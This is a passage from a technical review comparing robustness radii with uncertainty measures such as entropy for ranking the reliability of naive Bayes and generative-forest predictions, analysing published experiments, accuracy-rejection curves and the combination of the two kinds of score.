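The next table gives the values for X, Y and Z. The mutual information is for a large ensemble trained on 500 cases of each class. "Whole distribution" means that the perturbation applies to the joint distribution, and "components" means that it applies to the separate naive Bayes probabilities.

| Measure | X | Y | Z | Most to least reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
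| One minus maximum | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.015 | Z, then X and Y tied |
| Margin | 0.882 | 0.882 | 0.969 | Z, then X and Y tied |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.323 | 0.323 | 0.115 | Z, then X and Y tied |
| r_COR | 0.9375 | 0.9375 | 0.984 | Z, then X and Y tied |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.0008 | 0.009 | 0.002 | X, Z, Y |
| Contamination, whole distribution (r_glob) | 0.231 | 0.011 | 0.059 | X, Z, Y |
| Total variation, whole distribution | 0.150 | 0.006 | 0.032 | X, Z, Y |
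| Chi-squared, whole distribution | 0.36 | 0.010 | 0.065 | X, Z, Y |
| Contamination, components (r_loc) | 0.284 | 0.074 | 0.174 | X, Z, Y |
| Total variation, components | 0.197 | 0.044 | 0.095 | X, Z, Y |
| Chi-squared, components | 0.204 | 0.031 | 0.106 | X, Z, Y |

The measures split between the two orders by the information they use, not by whether they are uncertainty measures or robustness radii. The four that use only p(c|f), one of which is a radius, give the order that starts with Z. The measures that use more than p(c|f) give the order that starts with X. Among these, mutual information, the only uncertainty measure, uses retrained classifiers, the radii for the whole distribution use p(f), and the radii for the components use the separate probabilities of each feature value.

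With two classes, a radius that uses only p(c|f) gives the same ranking as entropy. A radius that uses more information can give a different ranking even with two classes, as it does for X and Y. With three or more classes, even a radius that uses only p(c|f) can rank predictions differently from entropy, and its ranking depends on the perturbation that defines it. The radius defined by contaminating the conditional probabilities ranks K below M, as the margin does, while the radius defined by limiting the odds ranks K above M.

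Radii that use more than p(c|f) can also agree with entropy, but only under special conditions. For instance, if every input were equally common, the global radius would rank inputs in the same order as the margin does and, with two classes, in the same order as entropy does.

Detavernier and De Bock remark that one measure may be interpretable as both uncertainty and robustness, and that such a measure would be perfect because it would capture both aspects of reliability. r_COR has both interpretations. *Federated Continual Learning Goes Online* (2024) lists the "Ratio of Confidence" among its uncertainty scores and credits it to work from 2000. For a single set of class probabilities, this score is the second-highest probability divided by the highest, which equals 1 − r_COR.

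r_COR does not distinguish X from Y, although only the prediction at Y reverses at hospital B. Although r_COR has two interpretations, it contains no more information than the probabilities it is computed from.

### Overconfident classifiers

Because r_COR depends only on the class probabilities, errors in those probabilities also affect it. Lassance and De Bock warn that r_COR may favour overconfident predictions, in which the classifier gives one class a high probability that the data do not support. They add that many uncertainty measures have the same weakness.

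The problem is worst when a probability is zero. Suppose the value b never occurred in class 2 in the training data, and the program added no constant to the counts. The classifier would give class 2 a probability of zero at Y, so the entropy would be 0. r_COR would be 1, its highest possible value, because no finite change in the odds can make an impossible class likely. The local radius would rise only from 0.074 to 0.080, because contamination can give the missing value a positive probability. If the program adds a constant, r_COR is below 1, but its value depends heavily on the size of that constant.

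Lassance and De Bock recommend checking a classifier's overall performance and calibrating it before computing the radius. If a classifier is calibrated, then, for example, 90% of the predictions to which it gives a probability of 0.9 are right. A common way to calibrate a neural network is to divide its logits, the raw scores from which it calculates the probabilities, by a constant called the temperature. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together.

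Such a correction changes the size of r_COR but not the ranking. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, explains why: the gap between the two highest scores is proportional to the log-odds of the top class against the runner-up, and a temperature rescales every such gap by the same factor. With a temperature of 2, odds of 16 to 1 become 4 to 1, and odds of 64 to 1 become 8 to 1. The radii of X and Z fall to 0.75 and 0.875, so Z still has the larger radius.

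With three classes, the same correction can change the ranking by entropy. Suppose an overconfident network gives one input the probabilities (0.889, 0.056, 0.056) and another (0.709, 0.291, 0), where the last probability is slightly above zero. Their entropies are 0.61 and 0.87 bits, so the first looks more certain. A temperature of 4 turns them into K and L, with entropies of 1.50 and 1.06 bits, so the second now looks more certain. By r_COR, the first is more robust both before and after the correction.

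This stability may be useful in practice. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) reports that several popular confidence scores based on a network's probabilities are sensitive to the scale of its logits. It proposes two margin-inspired scores based on the logits and finds them more reliable, even under moderate shifts. The simplest logit margin, the gap between the two highest logits, equals ln(p(ĉ|f)/p(c₂|f)), so it ranks predictions exactly as r_COR does.

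For the same reason, changing the temperature cannot correct a wrong ranking. In the example where naive Bayes counts one piece of evidence four times, it gives odds of 32 to 1 in favour of the less likely class, and the radius is 0.969, larger than those of X and Y. A higher temperature lowers all three radii but leaves their order and the predicted classes unchanged. Methods that correct each class or each range of probabilities separately can change the order, but they need labelled cases from the population on which the classifier will be used. Calibration with records from hospital A would not correct the probability at Y for hospital B.

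## Which measure finds the wrong predictions

A reliability ranking is useful if the predictions it ranks least reliable are wrong more often than the rest. An accuracy-rejection curve tests this by showing how accuracy on the remaining predictions changes as the tester discards the least reliable ones one by one. The area under the curve is the average accuracy along it.

Suppose a classifier makes five predictions and two are wrong. The table shows the accuracy of the remaining predictions for three rankings.

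| Discarded so far | Errors ranked first and second | Errors ranked first and third | Errors ranked first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Area | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

On average, discarding predictions at random gives an area equal to the classifier's accuracy, which is 0.60 here. The last ranking gives a smaller area, although it discards one of the two errors immediately.

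Even a perfect ranking has an area below 1, because the curve starts at the classifier's overall accuracy. For a large test set and an accuracy of a, the highest possible area is about a(1 − ln a). This is 0.950 for an accuracy of 70% and 0.995 for 90%. Areas from different datasets are therefore hard to compare.

The area also depends heavily on the few predictions that a measure ranks as most reliable, because they stay in the average until the end. If one of the top two predictions is wrong, swapping their ranks changes the area by 1/n, where n is the number of test cases. This change is 0.2 in the example and still 0.017 in a test set of 59 cases.

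### Artificial data

In their 2025 paper *Robustness quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock generated their own data so that they could control the size of the training set and the amount of distribution shift. Each case has one of three classes and four features, which take two, three, three and four values. The test distribution is a mixture of two distributions. In the first, which has a weight of 70%, the features are independent within each class, as naive Bayes assumes, and each class has a typical value for each feature that occurs with probability 0.85. The second, which has a weight of 30%, is a random distribution over all 216 combinations of class and feature values, which breaks the independence assumption and makes some errors unavoidable.

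The training data come from a mixture of this test distribution and another random distribution, which makes up 0%, 20% or 40% of the mixture. Each training set contains 25, 50 or 100 cases. For each of the nine combinations of share and training set size, Detavernier and De Bock drew ten mixtures and ten training sets from each, which gave 100 naive Bayes classifiers. They tested every classifier on the same 1,000 cases and averaged the curves for each of five uncertainty measures and two radii.

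With 100 training cases and no shift, the radii did about as well as the uncertainty measures. As the training sets shrank, the curves for the uncertainty measures fell, while those for the radii stayed relatively high. More shift also widened the gap, especially with little data. The radii lost much accuracy only in the hardest setting, with 25 cases and a 40% shift. Their curves also varied less between training sets. The local radius was slightly better for small training sets without shift, and the global radius was better when the data were scarce and shifted.

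The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't give the areas under them, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their size. The curve for epistemic uncertainty may also understate how well that measure works, because the paper's formula for it has a sign error. If the program contained the same error, it discarded predictions in the wrong order for that measure. The other four measures would not be affected.

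The design of the experiment may favour the radii, because its rare inputs are hard to classify. When all four features have the typical values of the most common class, the structured part of the mixture gives that class and those features a joint probability of about 0.15. The random part adds only 0.0014 on average, so the class is nearly certain as long as the other classes have different typical values. If the two three-valued features take untypical values instead, the structured part contributes about 0.0011, less than the random part's average contribution to each of the three classes. The class is then close to random. A naive Bayes classifier can't represent this accurately and may still be confident. The global radius includes the factor p(f), so it ranks these rare inputs as fragile.

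The shift also resembles the perturbation behind the global radius, since both contaminate a distribution by mixing in a share of another. However, the shift contaminates the training data, whereas the radius allows for contamination in the data on which the classifier is used. A different kind of shift might have helped the radii less.

### Fourteen public datasets

In March 2026, Detavernier and De Bock moved to real data, using 14 datasets from a public repository. They trained naive Bayes classifiers and generative forests of 30 trees on 60% of each dataset and tested them on the other 40%, unless the dataset came with its own test set. They compared six uncertainty measures with the global and local radii.

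They also made the task harder for naive Bayes by cutting the training set to 50, 100 or 200 cases and replacing 0%, 10% or 20% of its feature values with different values chosen at random. They averaged the results of seven random samples for each combination. They published areas for all datasets in the hardest setting, with 50 cases and 20% of values replaced.

In each of the three published comparisons, the local radius had the largest area on more datasets than any other single measure. Six uncertainty measures shared the remaining wins, so the next table also counts how often any radius had the largest area, and how often the local radius had a larger area than entropy.

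| Setting | Local radius best | Either radius best | Some uncertainty measure best | Local radius ahead of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, full training set | 6 of 14 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Generative forest, full training set | 7 of 14 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Naive Bayes, 50 cases and 20% noise | 9 of 14 | 10 | 4 | 12 |

Counting by family favours the uncertainty measures, because six measures have more chances to come first than two. This advantage is smaller on the ten datasets with two classes, where maximum probability, margin and entropy give the same ranking, so there are effectively four uncertainty measures against two radii. Both counts also identify the best measure from the test results, whereas a user has to choose one beforehand. The direct comparison with entropy is closer to that choice.

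Wins say nothing about the size of a difference, which the average area over the 14 datasets shows better.

| Setting | Entropy | Total uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty | Global radius | Local radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, full training set | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.880 | 0.833 | 0.887 |
| Generative forest, full training set | 0.847 | 0.879 | 0.886 | 0.861 | 0.896 |
| Naive Bayes, 50 cases and 20% noise | 0.830 | 0.834 | 0.827 | 0.801 | 0.842 |

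For naive Bayes with the full training set, the local radius wins most often, but its average is lower than entropy's because it loses by larger margins. With little, noisy data, its average is 0.012 higher than entropy's. From the first setting to the second, the average falls by 0.063 for entropy, 0.044 for the local radius and 0.032 for the global radius. This supports the claim that radii suffer less when the learned distribution is poor. However, the global radius is still the worst of the five measures in the second setting, so these results don't support using it on its own.

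Some individual datasets differ far more than the averages.

| Dataset and classifier | Entropy | Epistemic uncertainty | Global radius | Local radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPECT Heart, naive Bayes | 0.946 | 0.944 | 0.574 | 0.892 |
| Adult, naive Bayes | 0.919 | 0.904 | 0.747 | 0.889 |
| Student Performance Port, naive Bayes | 0.921 | 0.938 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| Student Performance Math, forest | 0.777 | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.962 |

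On SPECT Heart, a dataset of heart scans with 22 features, the global radius does worse than chance. The best measure's area of 0.9505 is possible only if the classifier is right at least 70% of the time, so discarding predictions at random would give an area of about 0.70 or more. The global radius has an area of 0.574, so it must rank many errors among the most reliable predictions.

Entropy fails similarly with forests on Student Performance Math, where the task is to predict whether a student passes. By the same reasoning, the forest is right at least 73% of the time, so entropy's area of 0.777 is at most about 0.04 better than random. Epistemic uncertainty, which compares ten retrained forests, has an area of 0.938 on the same predictions. Much of the local radius's lead over entropy therefore comes from a weakness in the forest's class probabilities that an ensemble also avoids.

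That weakness may come from how a generative forest combines its trees. A tree gets more weight when it assigns the input's features a high probability, so a leaf fitted to a few very similar cases can outweigh the other trees and push the class probability close to 0 or 1. The local radius is lower if strengthening the dissenting trees could reverse the prediction, so it can detect disagreement that isn't visible in the class probability. The study does not include the share of trees in an ordinary random forest that vote for the predicted class, which would be a stronger competitor than the generative forest's entropy.

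### Is the artificial noise a fair test?

Detavernier and De Bock plotted all nine combinations of training-set size and noise for Student Performance Port. The gap between radii and uncertainty measures grew as the data became scarcer and noisier, and noise had the stronger effect. The results for 50 noisy cases suggest that the pattern extends to many other datasets. However, an uncertainty measure was still best on Adult, SPECT Heart, the breast cancer data and a poll on healthy aging. They acknowledge that the trend is absent on some datasets and say the reasons need more study.

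The noise in this experiment is again a form of contamination, because replacing 20% of a feature's values at random turns its distribution within each class into a mixture of 80% the original distribution and 20% another. The local radius perturbs a component in the same way, although the contaminated distribution is again that of the training data. The local radius does best here, where the noise contaminates the components, whereas the global radius did best in the hardest settings of the artificial-data study, where the shift contaminated the whole distribution. This match between radius and type of contamination can't be the full explanation, because the local radius was also well ahead of the global one without any noise.

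Random noise makes every feature less informative at once, while a real shift, such as a new laboratory method, may change only one test result in one group of patients. None of the comparisons uses a classifier trained on data from one hospital, school or year and tested on data from another, which would be the most direct test of whether radii help with distribution shift.

The published areas also compare a full, clean training set with 50 noisy cases, so they cannot separate the effect of noise from the effect of having less data. Only the curves for Student Performance Port separate the two.

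### How much a single split can show

For the full training sets, Detavernier and De Bock report results from one split of each dataset into training and test cases. The smallest dataset, Lymphography, has 148 cases, so its test set has about 59. The local radius has a larger area there than entropy, 0.9507 compared with 0.9486. Swapping the two predictions that a measure ranks as most reliable changes the area by eight times that difference if exactly one of them is wrong.

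An earlier run shows how much the results depend on the split. In the December 2025 paper *Robustness and uncertainty*, Detavernier and De Bock tested naive Bayes on the same 14 datasets, with five of the six uncertainty measures. The table below compares the areas on four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Entropy, December | Local radius, December | Entropy, March | Local radius, March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
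| Heart Disease | 0.760 | 0.754 | 0.871 | 0.856 |
| German Credit | 0.834 | 0.838 | 0.871 | 0.878 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.997 |
| Lymphography | 0.944 | 0.942 | 0.949 | 0.951 |

On Heart Disease, both measures scored about 0.1 higher in March than in December, a change several times the difference between them in either run. Most of this change must come from the classifier's accuracy on a different set of patients. Comparing two measures on the same split removes that effect, but the winner can still change between runs. In December, an uncertainty measure was best on Breast Cancer and Lymphography, and a radius was best on the healthy aging poll. In March, a radius was best on the first two and an uncertainty measure on the poll. Overall, the uncertainty measures won nine to five in December and eight to six in March.

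SPECT Heart is an exception. Both radii have exactly the same areas in the two papers, probably because this dataset comes with its own test set, so there was no new random split.

The March results contain another sign of instability. On the smaller of two solar flare datasets, entropy has an area of 0.840 with the full training set of about 194 clean cases, but 0.856 with 50 noisy ones, and both radii also do better with the noisy cases. Better training data should not make a measure worse at finding errors, so the difference probably arises because the clean result comes from one split and the noisy result is an average of seven. The results are therefore more reliable in the noisy setting, where the radii do best.

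The datasets are not fully independent either. Two of the 14 concern solar flares and two concern student performance, and the radii do particularly well on the student data. A method that suits one dataset in a pair is likely to suit the other, so the 14 datasets provide somewhat less evidence than 14 independent ones would.

### Results at a fixed rejection rate

An average over all rejection rates is of little use to a hospital that can afford a second opinion for 10% of its patients. Detavernier and De Bock illustrate this with two rankings of the breast cancer cases. After 10% of the predictions are discarded, those that remain under the better ranking are over one percentage point more accurate and include fewer than half as many errors. Yet the areas under the two curves differ by only 0.001, because the curves coincide at higher rejection rates.

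Detavernier and De Bock therefore reported accuracies at four rejection rates in their September 2026 paper, which introduced the local radii for total variation and chi-squared divergence. They used 11 of the earlier datasets, ten of which have two classes, and averaged the results over ten random splits of each. The test sets had at most 500 cases and the forests had 25 trees. They left out the global radius and compared three local radii with six uncertainty measures. This table gives the average accuracy, in percent, for six of the nine measures.

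| Classifier and share discarded | Chi-squared radius | Total variation radius | Contamination radius | Total uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, 10% | 82.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 82.5 | 81.9 | 82.3 |
| Naive Bayes, 25% | 85.3 | 84.7 | 85.1 | 85.4 | 84.7 | 85.0 |
| Naive Bayes, 75% | 91.6 | 90.5 | 91.2 | 91.3 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| Naive Bayes, 90% | 93.1 | 91.7 | 92.6 | 92.3 | 92.5 | 91.9 |
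| Forest, 10% | 83.9 | 84.0 | 83.8 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.8 |
| Forest, 25% | 86.4 | 86.5 | 86.2 | 86.5 | 85.7 | 85.3 |
| Forest, 75% | 89.8 | 89.8 | 89.7 | 88.7 | 89.9 | 84.2 |
| Forest, 90% | 90.4 | 90.5 | 90.2 | 87.8 | 91.7 | 81.4 |

For naive Bayes, the choice of measure hardly matters at the rejection rates a hospital is likely to use. With 10% of the predictions discarded, all nine measures are within 0.6 percentage points of one another. Total uncertainty is slightly ahead at 10% and 25%, and the chi-squared radius is slightly ahead at 75% and 90%. Over all rejection rates, the areas for the nine measures range only from 0.877 to 0.884.

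The differences are larger for forests. When the user keeps only the predictions with the lowest entropy, accuracy rises to 85.3% and then falls to 81.4% as the selection becomes stricter. The forest's most confident predictions are thus less accurate than its moderately confident ones, which fits the weakness seen on Student Performance Math. The three local radii and epistemic uncertainty avoid this problem, and epistemic uncertainty reaches the highest accuracy, 90%. The total variation radius has an average area of 0.880, only slightly above epistemic uncertainty at 0.877, while entropy has 0.841.

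Counting wins and averaging accuracy again give different impressions. After discarding 90% of the naive Bayes predictions, entropy has the highest accuracy on five of the 11 datasets, including ties, and the chi-squared radius on three. Yet the chi-squared radius is 1.2 percentage points more accurate on average, so entropy must do much worse on some of the other datasets. On the smallest dataset, only 13 test predictions remain per split, so a single error changes the accuracy of that split by almost eight points.

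Detavernier and De Bock decline to name a best measure, because the ranking depends on the classifier, the rejection rate and the scoring method. They conclude only that all three local radii are competitive. This conclusion is more cautious than the one from March, and its evidence is better because the results are averaged over repeated splits. They leave tests on noisy or shifted data for later work.

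A user who has a forest but no access to its training data can in practice choose between entropy and a local radius, and the radius is clearly better at finding wrong predictions. For naive Bayes, or when an ensemble is already available, these results give little reason to replace an uncertainty measure with a radius.

### The odds-ratio radius against the forest radius

Lassance and De Bock reach a different result for forests. They compared r_COR with the local radius based on contaminating a generative forest, using 15 datasets of 569 to 45,312 cases, mostly with continuous features. They show curves averaged over 15 splits for two datasets. In one, both radii rank the predictions well and r_COR is slightly better. In the other, which concerns students, the forest radius is a poor guide to accuracy and r_COR is more consistent. They report similar behaviour on the other datasets and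 drop the forest radius from their remaining experiments.

They do not include entropy. But r_COR and entropy rank two-class predictions identically, so on any two-class dataset where r_COR beats the forest radius, entropy computed from the same probabilities beats it too. This conflicts with the March and September results for forests, where the local radius did far better than entropy on average.

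Lassance and De Bock note that their finding contrasts with earlier ones, and suggest this may be because the earlier work used naive Bayes or only discrete features. The first explanation does not fit the March study, which found a large advantage for the local radius in forests too. The second is possible, but the forest radius did badly on the student dataset, where only 19% of the features are continuous. The larger training sets may also matter, since they could give the forest better class probabilities. Running both radii and entropy on the same datasets, with and without the continuous features, would show which explanation is right.

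They also tested r_COR on gradient boosting, random forests, XGBoost (a widely used version of boosting) and generative forests. The curves rise for all four, so predictions with a larger radius are right more often. The best model can change as the user discards predictions. In one dataset, a random forest starts below both boosting models and overtakes them once the user has discarded about 20% of the predictions.

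### Choosing between two classifiers

Lassance and De Bock then use the radius to decide which of two classifiers to trust for each case. They start with the two classifiers that do best on a validation set, a set of labelled cases held back from training. For a new case, they divide the second classifier's radius by the first's and follow the second only if the ratio exceeds a threshold. One version uses the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on the validation set. The other uses the threshold above which the second classifier has the largest advantage over the first.

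The candidates were gradient boosting, a random forest and XGBoost. Lassance and De Bock compared their two methods with four existing ones, which judge the models by their performance on similar cases. They also compared their methods with using only the model that did best on the validation set. The table shows on how many of the 15 datasets each method beat that single model, with clean labels and after Lassance and De Bock corrupted some of the training and validation labels.

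| Method | Clean labels | 5% corrupted | 10% corrupted | 20% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius, highest validation accuracy | 10 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Radius, largest advantage | 11 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| KNORA-U | 10 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| KNORA-E | 9 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| META-DES | 10 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| MCB | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

With clean labels, the radius methods do about as well as the best of the other methods. When some labels are wrong, they beat the single model more often than any existing method. Lassance and De Bock suggest that looking for similar cases among many features is less stable than comparing two radii.

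The gains in accuracy are very small. Averaged over the 15 datasets with clean labels, the single model is right 89.57% of the time and the two radius methods 89.55% and 89.60%. With 5% of the labels corrupted, the single model is right 89.12% of the time and the radius methods 89.22% and 89.16%. One reason is that the three candidates often have similar accuracy, so switching between them can improve little.

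No method in the experiment compares the models' entropies, so the experiment does not show that a radius is better for this purpose than an uncertainty measure. The two could give different results even with two classes. Suppose the first model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.6 and the second model gives its predicted class 0.7. The ratio of their radii is 1.71. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.99, the ratio is only 1.11, so by radius the first pair is the stronger reason to switch. Entropy falls by 9% from 0.6 to 0.7 but by 83% from 0.9 to 0.99, so by entropy the second pair is the stronger reason. The measures disagree because a ratio depends on a measure's scale as well as on how it ranks predictions. Lassance and De Bock say that uncertainty measures could serve the same purpose and recommend trying both.

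### Missing comparisons

Different rankings can give the same accuracy-rejection curve, so a rank correlation would be a better test of how similar two rankings are. It is 1 when two measures order all predictions identically and close to 0 when their orders are unrelated. None of the Ghent comparisons reports a rank correlation between a radius and entropy. The scatter plots in the December and March papers cover only the breast cancer data.

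On SPECT Heart, for example, two rankings have areas of 0.574 and 0.946, so they must differ greatly. The code for the September study is public, so anyone could compute the correlations for all 11 datasets.

The closest published figures concern neural networks and radii for changes to the input rather than to the learned distribution. *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (2021) compares such radii with DeepGini, an uncertainty score based on the class probabilities. On one network, the correlation is between −0.34 and −0.40, depending on how the radius is estimated. This is a correlation between values, which can be weak even if the rankings agree closely. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) compares image classifiers' class probabilities with their robustness to random noise in the image, and describes the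 relationship as mild even for the more robust models. Neither result transfers directly to the radii of naive Bayes or forests.

No group outside Ghent appears to have repeated the comparison between these radii and uncertainty measures. The nearest outside work is *On the Correlation between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models* (Antonucci, Rossetto and Duvnjak, 2025). It tests whether predictions that are robust to changes in private features, such as a person's sex, are also more likely to be right, using Bayesian networks on 14 datasets with fairness concerns. It does not test whether a radius finds errors that entropy misses. Antonucci also developed the 2014 method behind the local radius, together with De Bock and de Campos.

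## What is gained by combining the two

Detavernier and De Bock's main experimental argument that uncertainty and robustness differ is that a ranking based on both can find more errors than a ranking based on either alone. They reason that adding the second measure could not help if both carried the same information.

Detavernier and De Bock start from the scatter plot for the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data, where the points spread across the plane instead of following a single curve. The March 2026 version uses aleatoric uncertainty in place of entropy. In both versions, the wrong predictions cluster where uncertainty is high and the global radius is small. They conclude that when cases have the same value on one measure, the other measure could still separate the more reliable cases from the less reliable ones.

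The plot is weaker evidence than it looks. This dataset has two classes, so cases with equal entropy also have equal margins, and their global radii differ only through p(f). The spread therefore shows that some combinations of features are more common than others. Errors would also cluster in that corner if both measures were rough estimates of a single quantity. Errors with ordinary entropy and an unusually small radius would be stronger evidence, but there are few errors of any kind, at most about 18 in some 273 test cases given the areas in the December study.

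### Averaging two rankings

Entropy and a radius are on different scales, so Detavernier and De Bock average positions instead of values. They rank all inputs by each measure, with position 1 for the least reliable. If an input has position n_u by uncertainty and n_r by robustness, its combined score is

h = γ × n_u + (1 − γ) × n_r

Inputs are discarded in order of increasing h, and the uncertainty ranking breaks ties. A weight of γ = 1 gives the uncertainty ranking, and γ = 0 gives the robustness ranking.

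In the following example with γ = 0.6, the predictions for A and B are wrong.

| Input | Prediction | n_u | n_r | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| B | Wrong | 3 | 1 | 2.2 |
| C | Right | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| D | Right | 4 | 2 | 3.2 |

Each measure alone ranks one error first and the other third, which gives an area of 0.67 under the accuracy-rejection curve. The combined ranking puts the two errors in the top two places and has an area of 0.79. Any weight between 0.25 and 0.75 would give the same result here, because each correct prediction looks doubtful by only one measure.

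In December 2025, Detavernier and De Bock tried a grid of weights and kept the one with the largest area on the training set. The classifier has already learned from those cases, so its mistakes on them may not resemble its mistakes on new ones. In March, Detavernier and De Bock added a correction μ, between −1 and 1, to the training weight γ_train:

γ* = (1 − μ)γ_train + μ if μ is positive

γ* = (1 + μ)γ_train otherwise

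A positive μ moves the weight towards uncertainty and a negative one moves it towards robustness. If γ_train is 0.6, for example, μ = 0.5 gives 0.8 and μ = −0.5 gives 0.3. Five-fold cross-validation on the training set selects the μ with the best average area. A separate validation set would protect better against overfitting, but it was not used because it would take training data away from the classifier.

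### Gains, ties and failures

On the larger of the two solar flare datasets, the December areas are 0.860 for entropy, 0.869 for the global radius and 0.884 for the two combined. On the breast cancer data, combining them raises the area only from 0.997 to 0.998 but leaves far fewer errors at low rejection rates.

The next table counts how the combination compares with the better of its two parts on the 14 datasets.

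| Classifier and measures | Better than both | Equal to the better one | Worse than the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, December: entropy, global radius | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Naive Bayes, December: entropy, local radius | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Naive Bayes, March: aleatoric, global radius | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Naive Bayes, March: aleatoric, local radius | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Forest, March: total, global radius | 1 | 9 | 4 |
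| Forest, March: total, local radius | 2 | 9 | 3 |

Detavernier and De Bock write in March that the combination wins in most cases, which is true only if ties count as wins. Many of the ties occur because the weight is 0 or 1, which reduces the combination to one of the two measures. On Adult, a census dataset, all the weight falls on uncertainty in every version of the experiment.

This comparison is strict because a user does not know beforehand which measure will be better. The average areas from March show what a user would gain over always using the same measure.

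| Classifier | Uncertainty alone | Global radius alone | Combined with global | Local radius alone | Combined with local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes (aleatoric) | 0.894 | 0.833 | 0.897 | 0.887 | 0.898 |
| Forest (total) | 0.879 | 0.861 | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.897 |

For naive Bayes, adding either radius to aleatoric uncertainty gains 0.003 or 0.004. For forests, the combination is clearly better than total uncertainty but only 0.001 better than the local radius. These small gains may be slightly overstated, because Detavernier and De Bock picked the uncertainty measures that had done best on the same test sets.

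The global radius is the weaker measure, but it gains more than the local radius from being combined with entropy. Sometimes the local radius alone is enough. On the larger solar flare dataset in December, its area of 0.893 is higher than that of either combination with entropy.

Some failures come from the choice of weight. For naive Bayes on Student Performance Port in March, the procedure gave γ = 1.00 for aleatoric uncertainty and the local radius, although 0.01 would have been best on the test set. The radius therefore had no effect on the combination, which had an area of 0.931, compared with 0.944 for the radius alone. On the healthy aging poll in December, the combination of entropy and the global radius scored 0.491, lower than both of its parts (0.496 and 0.516). In March, the combination of aleatoric uncertainty and the global radius beat both of its parts on the same poll.

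For forests, 23 of the 28 weights are exactly 0 or 1. Detavernier and De Bock acknowledge that this may indicate overfitting. A likely cause is that a forest makes very few errors on its own training cases, so almost every weight gives nearly the same training area. On Lymphography, the procedure put all the weight on the local radius, which gave an area of 0.898, although total uncertainty alone gave 0.909.

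The best weights on the test sets are mostly between 0 and 1, even for forests. This is weak evidence for combining the two, because the best of many weights on a finite test set will often beat both 0 and 1 by luck. The March paper does not give the areas at these weights, so the size of the missed gains is unknown.

### What a gain proves

Detavernier and De Bock are certainly right that a gain from combining two measures proves that their rankings differ. If two measures rank all inputs identically, then n_u equals n_r, and h gives the same ranking whatever the weight. For example, combining entropy with the odds-ratio radius in a two-class problem can never help if both use the same probabilities.

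An improvement from combining the two measures does not prove that they capture two kinds of fragility, because averaging two noisy measures of the same thing also reduces the noise. Suppose that two scores each equal the true risk of misclassification plus independent noise, and that the noise in each score varies as much between inputs as the risk does. Each score then has a correlation of 0.71 with the true risk, while their average has a correlation of 0.82.

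If adding a robustness radius to an uncertainty measure improves the accuracy-rejection curve, the radius may measure something other than the chance of error, or it may estimate that same chance with different mistakes. The curve is poorly suited to telling these explanations apart, because the best order for discarding predictions depends only on the true chance that each one is wrong. The improvement shows only that the uncertainty measure misjudged this chance for some inputs.

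Paplhám and colleagues consider a user who wants to limit both the total loss on accepted predictions and the regret, the part of the loss that a perfect model would avoid. They prove that even when the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties are known exactly, the best score is a weighted sum of the two, with at least as much weight on the epistemic part. These weights follow from the user's two goals, whereas the Ghent experiments have one goal, and γ depends on how well each measure happens to serve it.

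The weight γ is too unstable to show the relative importance of uncertainty and robustness for a dataset, which is how Detavernier and De Bock interpret it. When they combined aleatoric uncertainty with the local radius on German Credit, γ was 0.27 in the December paper and 0.76 in the March paper, while the best weight on the March test set was 0.10. The correction added in March may explain some of the change between the papers, but it doesn't explain why γ was so far from the best weight.

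### Comparisons that would tell more

A better test is to replace the radius with a second uncertainty measure. If the gain is just as large, it does not depend on robustness. The March results allow a version of this test, because total uncertainty is the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic estimates. For naive Bayes with the full training set, total uncertainty has a larger area than both of its parts on 7 of the 14 datasets, while the two combinations with a radius beat both of their parts on 4 and 8 datasets respectively. For forests, total uncertainty beats both parts on 7 datasets, and the two combinations with a radius do so on 2 and 1. With 50 noisy training cases, total uncertainty beats both parts on 12 datasets.

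Total uncertainty is not an exact control because it adds values instead of averaging positions and has no weight to tune. If aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are themselves different kinds of doubt, as one could argue, then combining measures also brings a gain within uncertainty quantification, so such a gain is not specific to robustness.

Work on text classification comes closer to the ideal control. In *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023) combined one minus the maximum probability with a measure of how unusual a text is for the network. One version of the second measure uses the probability density of the network's internal representation, a counterpart of p(f). Their method ranks texts close to the training data by the class probabilities alone. For other texts, it takes a weighted average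 of the two rankings, as Detavernier and De Bock later did, but with the weight chosen on validation data.

With the density version, the combination beat each of its parts on all eight datasets for one language model and on five for another. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts sorted by topic, the first model's total loss over all rejection rates was 433 for the class probabilities, 398 for the density and 371 for the combination. These experiments did not use a robustness radius. The gains tended to be smallest where the test texts differed most from the training texts. Vazhentsev and colleagues attribute this to errors on unfamiliar texts, which the density already catches alone.

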